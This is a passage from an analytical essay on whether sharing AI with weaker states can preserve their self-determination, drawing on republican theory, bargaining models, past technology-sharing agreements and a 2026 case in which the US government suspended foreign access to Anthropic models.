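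Others object that the possibility of a cut-off shouldn't matter if it is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supplier A has a 1% chance each year of stopping its service on a whim. Supplier B cannot legally or practically stop its service on purpose, but storms give it a 5% chance of failing each year. A health minister who cares only about reliability should choose A. A republican would say that B leaves R freer, because nobody at B has power over R. The minister might reasonably choose A anyway, since patients also matter. Non-domination is one value among several, and a government may trade some of it for better hospitals, but it should recognise that it is making that trade.

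R would still be dominated even if the supplier were kinder. To end the domination, R would need some control over the supplier's power to stop the service, or a good way to manage without the service.

### Institutions that people can call their own

Anna Stilz gives a different account in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). She argues that people are self-determining when their institutions reflect a political will that they share and have formed freely. They needn't agree with every decision, as long as they value making decisions together and accept how they make them. She compares this to hiring in a university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues' choices but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she preferred.

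A foreign AI supplier could overrule a state much as the dean overruled the department. Suppose R's parliament decides that its benefits office should give applicants the benefit of the doubt, and the supplier then updates the model so that it flags more claims as fraud. Even if the new version were more accurate, the supplier would have overruled R's decision about how to treat its poorest citizens.

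*Sovereign AI* (2025) asks whether a country's own AI would still compromise its sovereignty if the training data reflected the values and political ideology of others. Foreign origin alone doesn't compromise sovereignty. Turkey adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's in 1926 and still governed itself, because only its own parliament could amend the code. A ministry that uses a foreign model is in a similar position if it can test the model, adapt it and refuse updates, but not if it has to accept whatever version the supplier is running.

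Stilz's account is less helpful to recipients that want a say in the leading state's decisions. She denies that everyone affected by a decision should get a vote on it. When Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, it affected their interests but didn't owe them a vote on its admissions policy. Similarly, a people may make its own choices as long as it does no injustice to others. A leading state could argue that its AI policy is such a choice. Young would give R more of a say, because she thinks those adversely affected may demand to negotiate the terms. Stilz and Young would probably agree if the leading state's policy threatened R's essential rights, since Stilz thinks international bodies should regulate such decisions.

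She also doubts that votes would do much for self-determination. Someone with one vote among billions barely controls the result, and the majority can impose its views. In her hypothetical example, American authorities annex their zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a joint referendum in which the far more numerous Americans outvote the Germans. The Germans do not govern themselves, even though everyone has an equal vote. R could likewise have a seat on a world AI council and still be outvoted on matters that it should decide alone.

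For some cross-border problems, Stilz prefers a commission that hears all sides and lets them contest or appeal its rulings. R might gain more from the right to challenge a suspension of its hospital service than from a tiny share of the votes on everything. But Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that only the G7 countries took part in all of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none, so most governments had neither a vote nor a hearing in them.

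### Redistribution as a condition of self-rule

Leaders of newly independent states made a related argument half a century before anyone proposed sharing frontier models. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew studies figures such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica. She argues that they wanted to remake the existing world of nation states, not just join it as historians have often suggested. In her account, they believed that independence and a UN seat would not protect a poor country from domination by rich ones. They helped turn self-determination into a right at the United Nations, tried to form regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, and finally tried to change the rules of the world economy.

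Their last project led to the declaration on a New International Economic Order, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 May 1974. It affirmed each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, including the right to nationalise them. It called for fairer prices for raw materials, supervision of transnational corporations, and access to modern science and technology in forms suited to developing economies. It also called for assistance without political or military conditions.

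In Getachew's account, the supporters of this programme compared poor countries to workers whose labour had helped make the rich countries rich. Nyerere called for a trade union of the poor. The comparison explains why they regarded redistribution as a right rather than charity. A worker with a union contract can claim the same money as one who depends on the boss's kindness, without having to stay on good terms with the boss. The previous section's arguments about distributive justice mostly concern how much a poor country should receive. The leaders of the 1970s also cared about the terms, because money that a donor could withdraw at will would have left their countries subordinate to the donor.

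The programme mostly failed. The declaration was not binding, the United States and several other rich countries resisted it, and the debt crisis of the 1980s left many of its supporters borrowing on conditions that constrained much of their domestic policy. The comparison with workers was also flawed, because a state is not one person, and a dictator could collect the higher price of copper without sharing any of it with the population.

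Recipients of AI would have less leverage than the oil producers of that time, which could take over wells on their own territory. If R seized a foreign company's data centre, the model's owner might disable the software remotely, and R would still need the next generation of chips from abroad.

### Is this colonialism?

Some critics regard foreign AI as a new form of colonialism. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology companies now seek the kind of control over African societies that colonial powers once took by force, and that imported systems hold back local ones. Sharing the benefits of AI might not answer this criticism. Wiaterek and Snoeij write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that "sharing" may resemble dependency, and that talk of benefits can hide how companies extracted them. They give the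 example of global health, where poorer countries provide genetic resources for research but usually get no share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. A country might see a similar pattern in AI if its people label data for low wages and then receive a discount on the finished model.

Colonialism in the ordinary sense meant conquest and foreign rule. R's situation is different because its parliament can ban a chatbot, a power colonies didn't have over their governors. Nkrumah's term "neo-colonialism" fits better. He applied it in 1965 to countries that were independent in theory while outsiders directed their economies and so their policies. The term would fit a country whose ministries all run on a single foreign system, but not one that uses three suppliers and could switch next month. The charge of colonialism is therefore most useful as a reason to examine who holds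 power over whom, and how much.

### How dependence builds up

A supplier's power over a recipient state, R, can grow even if their contract stays the same. One rough measure of that power is the largest demand R would accept to keep the service. In an invented example, the service is worth 100 to R, a rival's service is worth 90, and having no service is at first worth 0.

| R's situation | R's best option if it refuses | Largest demand R would accept |
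|---|---|---|
| New customer, switching costs 5 | Rival: 90 − 5 = 85 | 15 |
| After some years, switching costs 60 | Rival: 90 − 60 = 30 | 70 |
| No rival available | Go without: 0 | 100 |
| No rival, and R has scrapped its old system | Go without: −40 | 140 |

In the last case, R would accept a demand at a loss of 140 to keep a service worth 100, leaving it worse off than if it had never joined. Clerks who knew the paper files have retired, and nobody can run the courts without the software. Dennis and colleagues warn that an agreement can begin on favourable terms and become a means of coercion once the recipient relies on it.

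The supplier can use this power to change R's policies as well as the price R pays. It might ask R to drop a privacy law or support it in a border dispute. A clause that commits R to one company's cloud makes switching harder from the start. Dependence can also grow without bad intent, as staff get used to a good system and integrate it with everything else. *Sovereign AI* argues that a nation has to choose which components of AI to control and which dependencies to accept. R could perhaps depend on the supplier for translation but keep a second system for payments and hospital records.

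### When does a hard bargain become coercion?

R may sign an agreement because every alternative is worse. Its consent can still be genuine, as it can be when people accept jobs for the same reason. Coercion usually requires a threat, and Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) suggested a way to recognise one. A threat leaves someone who refuses it worse off than they would otherwise be, whereas an offer leaves someone who accepts it better off. The difficulty is to say what would otherwise happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

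Three invented cases show how this applies to AI:

- A leading state that has never supplied R asks a very high price for access. This is a hard bargain.
- A leading state tightens its chip controls on R and then offers to relax them in return for a treaty, as in the earlier example. This is a threat, since R would otherwise have had the chips.
- A ten-year agreement ends, and the leading state will renew it only in return for R's votes. R has come to expect the service, but nobody promised renewal. The proposal looks more like a threat if the leading state had encouraged R to scrap its old system.

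The first case also changes if R has a right to some minimum of AI. The leading state, like the slave owner, would then be demanding something in return for what it already owed. So people who disagree about distributive justice will also disagree about which bargains are coercive.

International law offers recipients little protection against economic pressure. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters that each should decide freely, such as its political and economic system. But the court did not find that the United States broke this rule by ending aid to Nicaragua, cutting the country's sugar quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. A group of African, Asian and Latin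 American states wanted to include economic pressure, but the conference adopted only a separate declaration condemning it. A treaty that a recipient signed under the threat of losing its AI would therefore probably be valid.

Conditions meant to protect everyone are easier to defend. Stilz thinks that securing basic justice for others is the only good reason to force a self-determining people to submit to global institutions. A rule against hosting dangerous AI projects could pass that test. But safety rules can also preserve a hierarchy. Dennis and colleagues say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the world safer but entrenched an inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states that has become more contentious over time. They also note that recipients may be less able to use shared computing power for their own purposes if donors build monitoring into it. As with inspections, such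 monitoring would be less objectionable if it applied equally to the leading state.

### Every country depends on somebody

An obvious objection is that no state is self-sufficient. Japan imports most of its energy, and few people would say it doesn't govern itself.

Young's distinction between interdependence and unequal dependence answers much of this. Japan can buy oil and gas from many sellers, who also need its money. Suppose R's supplier relies on a mineral from R and would lose 80 without it. The supplier would then hesitate to demand 70, as it does in the second row of the table, because R could retaliate. A country with no such mineral and too few customers to matter to the supplier has no comparable protection. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain for others as well as itself, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. But R would need India to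 care about R's interests, and might end up depending on India instead.

A second reply is that states exercise their sovereignty when they bind themselves by treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923, in the *Wimbledon* case, that the right to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. This seems right, so restrictions alone don't show that R has lost its self-determination. But a state can use this right to make a bad agreement. If both sides must obey a ruling about the treaty, R has limited its freedom without putting itself under the supplier's power. If the supplier decides for itself when R has broken the rules, R has also put itself under the supplier's power.

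The strongest reply is that a state may be more dominated if it refuses the agreement, since the leading state's wider power over it doesn't depend on whether it uses the leading state's models. Someone who objects to domination should therefore compare all the power that others would have over the state with and without the agreement. An agreement that created a new dependence could still reduce the total, provided that it also restrained the leading state.

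### Governments that would turn AI on their own people

If R's government were less decent than assumed so far, it might use shared AI to track its critics, then object to foreign interference when the supplier complained. Young thinks the idea of non-interference is seriously flawed because it protects a government from outsiders but does nothing for the minorities or women that government oppresses. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, similarly argues that domination at one level can reinforce domination at another. For example, a foreign company may dominate a government that uses the company's tools to dominate its citizens.

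Pettit would deny full protection to a government that does not represent its people. He thinks every people has a claim not to be dominated from outside, but that only a state that represents its people can make this claim for itself. He allows that foreign control over an oppressive state may sometimes help that state's people. On this view, a supplier that could still switch off an oppressive state's surveillance system might help the people living there.

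Gädeke disagrees. She argues that even an oppressed people has a basic power to remake its institutions, and that whoever dominates its state also dominates that power. She adds that domination is a lasting relationship, so using it for good on one occasion doesn't justify it. Suppose the foreign supplier disables a dictator's cameras and protesters then overthrow him. The new parliament would depend on the same supplier, which could switch off its systems too, so the people would still be under foreign domination.

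This argument works against an unlimited power to switch systems off, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give surveillance tools to a dictator. The supplier could refuse to provide them, or agree with the government in advance on a short list of forbidden uses and let an independent body decide whether any had occurred. Young would let outsiders intervene against internal domination, but wants the peoples concerned to take part in deciding when. Such a process might be too slow to save the first people arrested. Emergency suspensions could help if they spared hospitals and other essential services, and lapsed quickly unless the independent body confirmed them.

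Not every undemocratic state is such a case. Stilz thinks that a constitutional monarchy can be legitimate if it protects basic rights and its people freely accept it and have some way to change it. Such a state has a right not to be forced to become a democracy. On this view, a supplier would wrong the people of such a state by making elections a condition of access, but not by asking for an end to torture.

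### Four tests for a recipient

A government can't remove every dependence, but these questions, drawn from the arguments above, can help it find out how much power an agreement would give the supplier.

| Test | Question | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Could we leave within a year and keep essential services running? | The supplier holds the only usable copy of our records |
| Alternatives | Could somebody outside the supplier's control replace it? | Both suppliers need export licences from one government |
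| Voice | Can we contest changes to the model, the price or the rules before they take effect? | The ministry learns of changes from users' complaints |
| Neutral dispute settlement | Does someone independent decide whether we broke the terms? | The supplier judges its own case and can suspend us meanwhile |

A supplier has less power over a country that can leave and has alternatives. Voice and neutral dispute settlement restrain the power that remains. A country that can easily switch suppliers can manage with a simple contract, because it can leave if it is treated badly. A country with only one possible supplier can't, so it needs a much stronger voice and much stronger dispute settlement. A country that is weak on all four is dominated, even if its supplier treats it well.

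The free service offered to R at the start fails on voice and dispute settlement, since the leading state may stop it for any reason. R has partial control over whether it could manage without the service, and could test this by turning it off for a week every year. If the courts stopped working during that week, R would need to train clerks, keep a simpler system ready or pay for a second supplier before agreeing to rely on the service any further.

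## Would a leading state keep its promise once it no longer needed the others?

Even if a country tests whether its courts would run without a foreign supplier, it can't test what that supplier will want in ten years. A leading state may sign a sharing agreement because it needs foreign minerals, engineers, customers or allies. If its own AI later makes most of these unnecessary, it will have lost much of its reason to keep the agreement. This is a commitment problem, in which a party benefits from making a promise now but not from keeping it later.

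### Why a good bargain can fall apart

The idea comes from the study of war. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should always be some peaceful split that both prefer. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that no authority above them can enforce the deal. He compares the states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again and again doesn't solve the problem, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

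A state that is growing stronger has a similar problem. In an invented example, two states divide benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of those benefits. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will soon have an 80% chance.

| | Rising state | Declining state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 × 80 = 32 | 0.6 × 80 = 48 |
| A split that both prefer to war now | 45 | 55 |
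| What the rising state can insist on later | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 36 |

Both states would do better with the 45–55 split than with a war today. But once the rising state can get 64 by fighting, it won't settle for 45. The declining state can foresee this, and if it cares about the long run, it may prefer fighting now for 48 to getting 36 later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains many such breakdowns, including coups and civil wars, with one condition. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side takes what it could secure alone. Here the surplus is 100 − 32 − 48, or 20, and the rising state's prospects improve by 32. If its chance of winning rose only to 60%, its prospects would improve by 16, and the declining state would keep 52 by waiting. The speed of the shift matters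 as much as its size, because the same rise spread over decades might never exceed the surplus in any one year.

Fearon assumes that both states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the weaker one still can't rely on the deal, even if neither is greedy or dishonest. It attacks, he writes, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Recipient states have the same fear about the terms on which a leading state will renew an AI agreement. Few could fight the leading state, but they can stay out of the agreement, keep their old systems running or ask for more of the benefits at the start.

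A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A treaty that requires R to stop training its own models has the same drawback if it leaves R less able to resist the next demand.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a United States that has far more powerful AI than anyone else and wants to convince its rivals that it won't threaten their survival. They distinguish two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a state whose economy AI has made many times larger. The government itself may also change, because new people take office or because power changes what existing leaders want. This second difficulty arises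 even without a dramatic advance in AI, since a ten-year access commitment would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

### What it costs to break a promise

Most recipients will never have to choose between an agreement and a war, so a repeated game describes their position better. In an invented example, a leading state gains 30 once by breaking its promise, perhaps by selling its own companies the computing capacity it had reserved for others. In every later year, it loses *c* because other countries cooperate with it less. The leader has a discount factor of 0.9, so it counts a loss of 1 next year as 0.9 today, a loss of 1 the year after as 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 9, so the total discounted loss is 9*c*.

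At *c* = 5 the leader would lose 45 to gain 30, so it keeps its promise. If AI lets it replace foreign labour and suppliers, and *c* falls to 3, it would lose only 27, so it breaks the promise. The leader's choice changes at a *c* of about 3.3. It also depends on patience. With a discount factor of 0.8 the weights add up to only 4, so even at *c* = 5 the leader would lose just 20. A government that thinks mainly about the next election could therefore break a promise that its country has good reason to keep.

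The leader's good behaviour before the change gives the recipients little evidence that it will keep its promise afterwards. Suppose the leader knows that *c* will be 5 for three more years and then zero. If it broke the promise today, it would gain 30 and lose about 12, a net gain of about 18. If it waited three years to break it, it would gain 30 and lose nothing, which is worth about 22 to it today. A leader that intends to break its promise would therefore keep it for those three years, just as an honest one would.

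Concentration lowers *c*. If several states have frontier models, the customers of one that breaks its promise can go elsewhere. If only one has them, its customers may be furious but will probably go on paying. These invented figures show how the total might fall from 5 to 3:

| Yearly cost to the leader of breaking its promise | Several suppliers, and AI still needs foreign workers | One supplier, and AI replaces most of them |
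|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lost foreign engineers and data workers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dearer minerals and components | 1 | 1 |
| Less diplomatic help | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

The leader may also lose more by breaking a promise to some partners than to others. The United States would lose a lot by breaking a promise to the Netherlands or Taiwan, on which its chip supply depends, and much less by breaking one to a country with few customers and no part in that supply. A small country therefore can't infer much about how the leader will treat it from how the leader treats important partners, unless those partners would retaliate on the small country's behalf.

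This affects whether a country should join an agreement or buy on the market. In the earlier comparison, a country with a 40% risk of losing its market supply needed to be more than 64% confident that the promise would hold. If it thinks there is an even chance that *c* will fall below 3.3 during the agreement, it can't reasonably be more than about 50% confident, so it should decline to join. The same shift might make the market riskier too, but even with a 50% risk of losing its market supply, the country would need 55% confidence, so it should still decline.

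### Nuclear technology for peaceful use

No earlier agreement to share technology faced a shift in power like the one MacAskill and Hadshar imagine. But several show how leading states acted when keeping a promise became more expensive or seemed more dangerous.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for a bargain over AI safety. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. A handful of countries held nuclear energy technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and West Germany.

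In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year, and in 1978 they published common export guidelines. These called for restraint in transferring the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can be used for power stations or bombs. The group now has 48 member governments. Many developing countries complained that suppliers had narrowed Article IV without consulting them. The suppliers could correctly answer that the article never promised any particular machine, so its vague wording gave those countries little protection.

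The treaty's members did receive substantial benefits. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most of those countries started with foreign technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses a technical cooperation fund of roughly €90 million a year to help some 150 countries and territories with applications such as radiotherapy and pest control. Only about a dozen countries can enrich uranium. The suppliers thus shared the technology's uses widely but kept most of the means of producing fuel to themselves. Leading states would probably like to share AI in much the same way.

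The United States made a more specific promise to India in 1963, when it agreed to supply enriched uranium to the Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress required recipients of American nuclear exports to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. India refused. After years of argument and delayed shipments, India was able to keep the station running because France agreed to take over the supply in the early 1980s, about a decade before the agreement was due to end.

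In the repeated game, the Indian test increased what suppliers thought they would gain by withholding the most sensitive technology. They still shared some technology, partly because they wanted customers and partly because they wanted other states to stay in the nuclear treaty. A member that left might build a bomb, though only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Most members of an AI agreement would have no comparable threat.

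The comparison between nuclear power and AI is also weaker technically. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, whereas a supplier can switch off a hosted model within minutes. Enriching uranium requires equipment that a power station doesn't, so suppliers could share power stations without sharing enrichment technology. A single AI model may help the same user find software flaws, whether for defence or attack, which makes it harder to decide what is safe to share.

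### The seabed duty that never took effect

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contained a much firmer promise. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an international mining body, the Enterprise, to work alongside private companies. Any company that wanted a mining contract had to agree to transfer its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't get it on the open market. Developing countries that applied to mine could benefit from the same commitment.

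A few groups of companies, mostly from the United States, Western Europe, Japan and Canada, held the seabed mining technology. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the United States voted against it and several other industrial countries stayed out. President Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, among other provisions. The United States had already passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, so it had a fallback that didn't require sharing anything.

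By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. These countries faced running an expensive mining regime without the states that had the money and machines. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted a second agreement, which removed the transfer duty. The Enterprise and developing countries would now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and could ask for cooperation if they failed. This agreement applied provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the convention came into force, so no company ever had to transfer technology under the original duty.

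The United States had never given its word, so this was not a case of a leading state breaking a promise. The arrangement was weak because a majority voted to impose duties on a minority that owned the technology and could refuse to join. Falling metal prices and free-market policies in the 1980s made the industrial countries even less willing to accept those duties. A United Nations vote obliging AI companies to share their models could fail in the same way.

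Developing countries had bargaining power over seabed minerals that they lack over AI. A mining company wants other states to recognise its claim to a site that no country owns, so developing countries had something to offer. An AI company needs no such recognition from them. On the other hand, nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1994, so developing countries lost little at the time by giving up the duty. They would lose far more by giving up access to an AI service that already ran their hospitals.

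### Two billion doses by the end of 2021

COVAX was a programme for buying COVID-19 vaccines and distributing them fairly among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research coalition CEPI set it up in 2020, and aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered fewer than half of them by then, reaching one billion on 15 January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received even one dose from any source. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023, when most countries needed them far less.

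Only a few countries had manufacturers that could make Covid-19 vaccines, and rich governments ordered from them first, while COVAX was still raising money. In the medical journal *BMJ*, So and Woo reported that buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, 51% of them for countries with 14% of the world's people. COVAX also relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government stopped most exports until November to keep doses at home, so COVAX's contract with the company was of little use during those months.

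The temptation to break the promise had grown, though no state had become powerful enough to ignore the rest. In the repeated game, a leader with *c* at 5 faces a future loss of 45 if it breaks its promise, so it keeps the promise when breaking it would gain 30. If an emergency raises that gain to 60, the leader breaks the promise. An AI agreement could therefore fail well before anybody builds a superintelligent system. A wave of cyberattacks might be enough, if the leading state wanted its best models and most of its computing power for its own defence.

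Two people can't use the same vaccine dose, but an AI model can serve a clinic in R without leaving a clinic at home with less, as long as there is computing power to spare. AI may therefore be easier to share than vaccines, except in a shortage. But a person who has had a dose keeps the protection whatever the supplier does next, while a country whose AI access is cut off after a year keeps only the experience it has gained and the work it has already done.

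### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, having written it partly because of what happened with COVAX. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, sets out the main terms of the agreement's Article 12. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. Under legally binding contracts, it would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. If every manufacturer took part and they made 10 billion vaccine doses in total in a year, WHO would get two billion, as many as COVAX had aimed for, and at least one billion of those would be free.

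So far the terms have delivered nothing. States can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. They missed their first deadline in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, although negotiators reported significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds should follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. After that, 60 states would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, home to some of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026.

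The dispute over the annex is a commitment problem that could play out within weeks. A country that detects a new virus has a sample and a genetic sequence that every vaccine company wants. Once laboratories abroad have both, they no longer need that country's help, and the vaccines may reach it much later or not at all. Developing countries therefore want companies to register and sign enforceable contracts with WHO before they receive anything. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries have resisted such a requirement. Some of the proposals they have pressed for would let users obtain the data anonymously, which would make it hard to work out who owed what.

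Neither side has compromised easily. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round raised the issue of contracts. Negotiators have also had to settle who may produce the vaccines under licence and whether companies will pay a share of their revenue. Developed countries say their position is about urgency and flexibility, and a contract that delayed a sample by a week could indeed lead to deaths everywhere. The annex is supposed to get contracts signed between pandemics, which would avoid that delay.

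A country that depends on others for AI is in a weaker bargaining position than a country with a new virus. A virus can appear anywhere, so even a poor country could hold the first sample, and companies would need it at once. Hardly any country has something that AI developers need so urgently. Countries that supply critical minerals or chip-making equipment come closest, and developers will need more from them next year. Data, like a virus sample, can't be taken back once it is shared, so a country that hands over medical records to train a model can't recover them if the promised discount never arrives.

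A binding contract with a manufacturer also doesn't oblige that manufacturer's government to let the doses leave the country, a problem COVAX ran into. The Pandemic Agreement asks governments to keep emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, but it doesn't forbid them. An AI company's promise to R wouldn't oblige its government to allow exports either, as customers abroad learned in June 2026.

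### Reputation and the law at home

Leading states sometimes keep promises they would rather break. If a government cheats one partner, others may ask for more security or payment in advance, so the loss extends well beyond the broken agreement. This concern for reputation is already part of *c*, but it is unclear how much of it would remain once the leading state no longer needed the others.

Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to its reputation would be enough to restrain a state with overwhelming power. Other countries punish a state for breaking a promise by refusing it something later, and a state that powerful may no longer want anything from them. Voters at home might not object if breaking a promise to foreigners made them better off. Patell and Guest do cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the damage leaders suffer from publicly breaking promises can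 make their assurances credible. They also think that a hegemon would lose something by ruling through fear when it could be admired for its prosperity, but they don't expect this remaining damage to be enough on its own.

Expensive gestures of goodwill don't solve the problem either, because a dishonest leader can afford them too. In the example above, breaking the promise after three years was worth about 22 to the leader today, so it would be willing to spend 10 on a new hospital for R if that stopped R from preparing for a cut-off. Patell and Guest therefore think it is more promising to have the leader bear costs that it recovers only if it keeps its word.

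Their conclusions are bleakest for a leader that is certain to gain overwhelming power, and more hopeful under more realistic uncertainty. If rivals doubt that such power is possible, or expect to catch up within a few years, a promise only has to be fairly credible for a limited time. R may also benefit, since a five-year agreement while three companies are competing for its business is much more believable than a permanent one.

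Domestic law can make a promise harder to break, since a government may first have to change a statute in public. But the legislature can amend or repeal that statute. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. At Tarapur, a new American law made it harder for the United States to keep a promise it had already made.

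Britain's law on foreign aid is a closer parallel to benefit-sharing. In 2015 Parliament legally required the government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid each year. Ministers who missed the target had to explain why to Parliament, but nobody could sue them for the money. In 2021 the government cut the figure to 0.5%, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027. The law remained in force throughout. It probably delayed the first cut and certainly made it more embarrassing. A benefit-sharing law would protect recipients better if it let them, or companies contracted to serve them, go to court.

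### Interests that would outlast the shift

A very powerful state could still have selfish reasons to keep some promises, such as wanting other countries to follow safety rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two rival blocs. Suppose each bloc values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it defected first. If losing is worth nothing, defecting is worth 1.125 on average, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. A 10% risk of catastrophe lowers the value of defecting to about 1.01, and counting the harm from the catastrophe can easily make defecting the worse choice.

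*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more sceptical of commitments, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs once a state's survival is at stake. The two positions are compatible, because a state that believes racing would probably destroy it has no wish to race, whether or not it has promised anything. But the leader's interest in avoiding this shared danger protects R only if R can affect the danger. If the leader could detect and stop a reckless project in R without R's help, it would have no need to share benefits in return for R's cooperation.

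Rising states can also reassure others by limiting their own strength. Fearon notes that a state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new power to avoid an attack, much as European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. In Chadefaux's model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over what makes them powerful and know everything relevant about each other. For AI, that could mean dividing up chips or model weights, though a leading state would have little reason to do this for a country as weak as R. Shared ownership, which countries once had in the satellite organisation Intelsat, can also give partners more security than a promise.

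The same growth that makes the leader independent could also make generosity cheaper. If its economy doubles, a fixed payment to R takes half as large a share of its income. In the repeated game, the gain from breaking the promise might fall from 30 to 20, so a loss of 27 would be enough to deter the leader from breaking it. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, though. Rich donor countries gave about 0.5% of their combined national income in the early 1960s and 0.37% in 2023, when they were several times richer per head.

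Wealth also doesn't make every promise easier to keep. A promise not to use AI to pressure R requires no sacrifice while the leader lacks the power to do so, but once it has that power, keeping the promise means giving up a real opportunity. A yearly payment, by contrast, becomes easier to afford as the leader grows. R should therefore trust a promise of money more than a promise of restraint, even though restraint would do more to protect its self-government.

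## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

In June 2026 the American government withdrew foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models with a single letter. This broke no treaty, because no country had one that guaranteed access, and most users got the models back within three weeks. The case is still the clearest evidence of how secure access is when a model belongs to a company in another country.

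Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, the programme had just grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

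### Nineteen days

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the order applied "until further notice" and that any exception would need a government licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

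That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and on Monday the company's technical staff met officials in Washington. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

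| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved American institutions |
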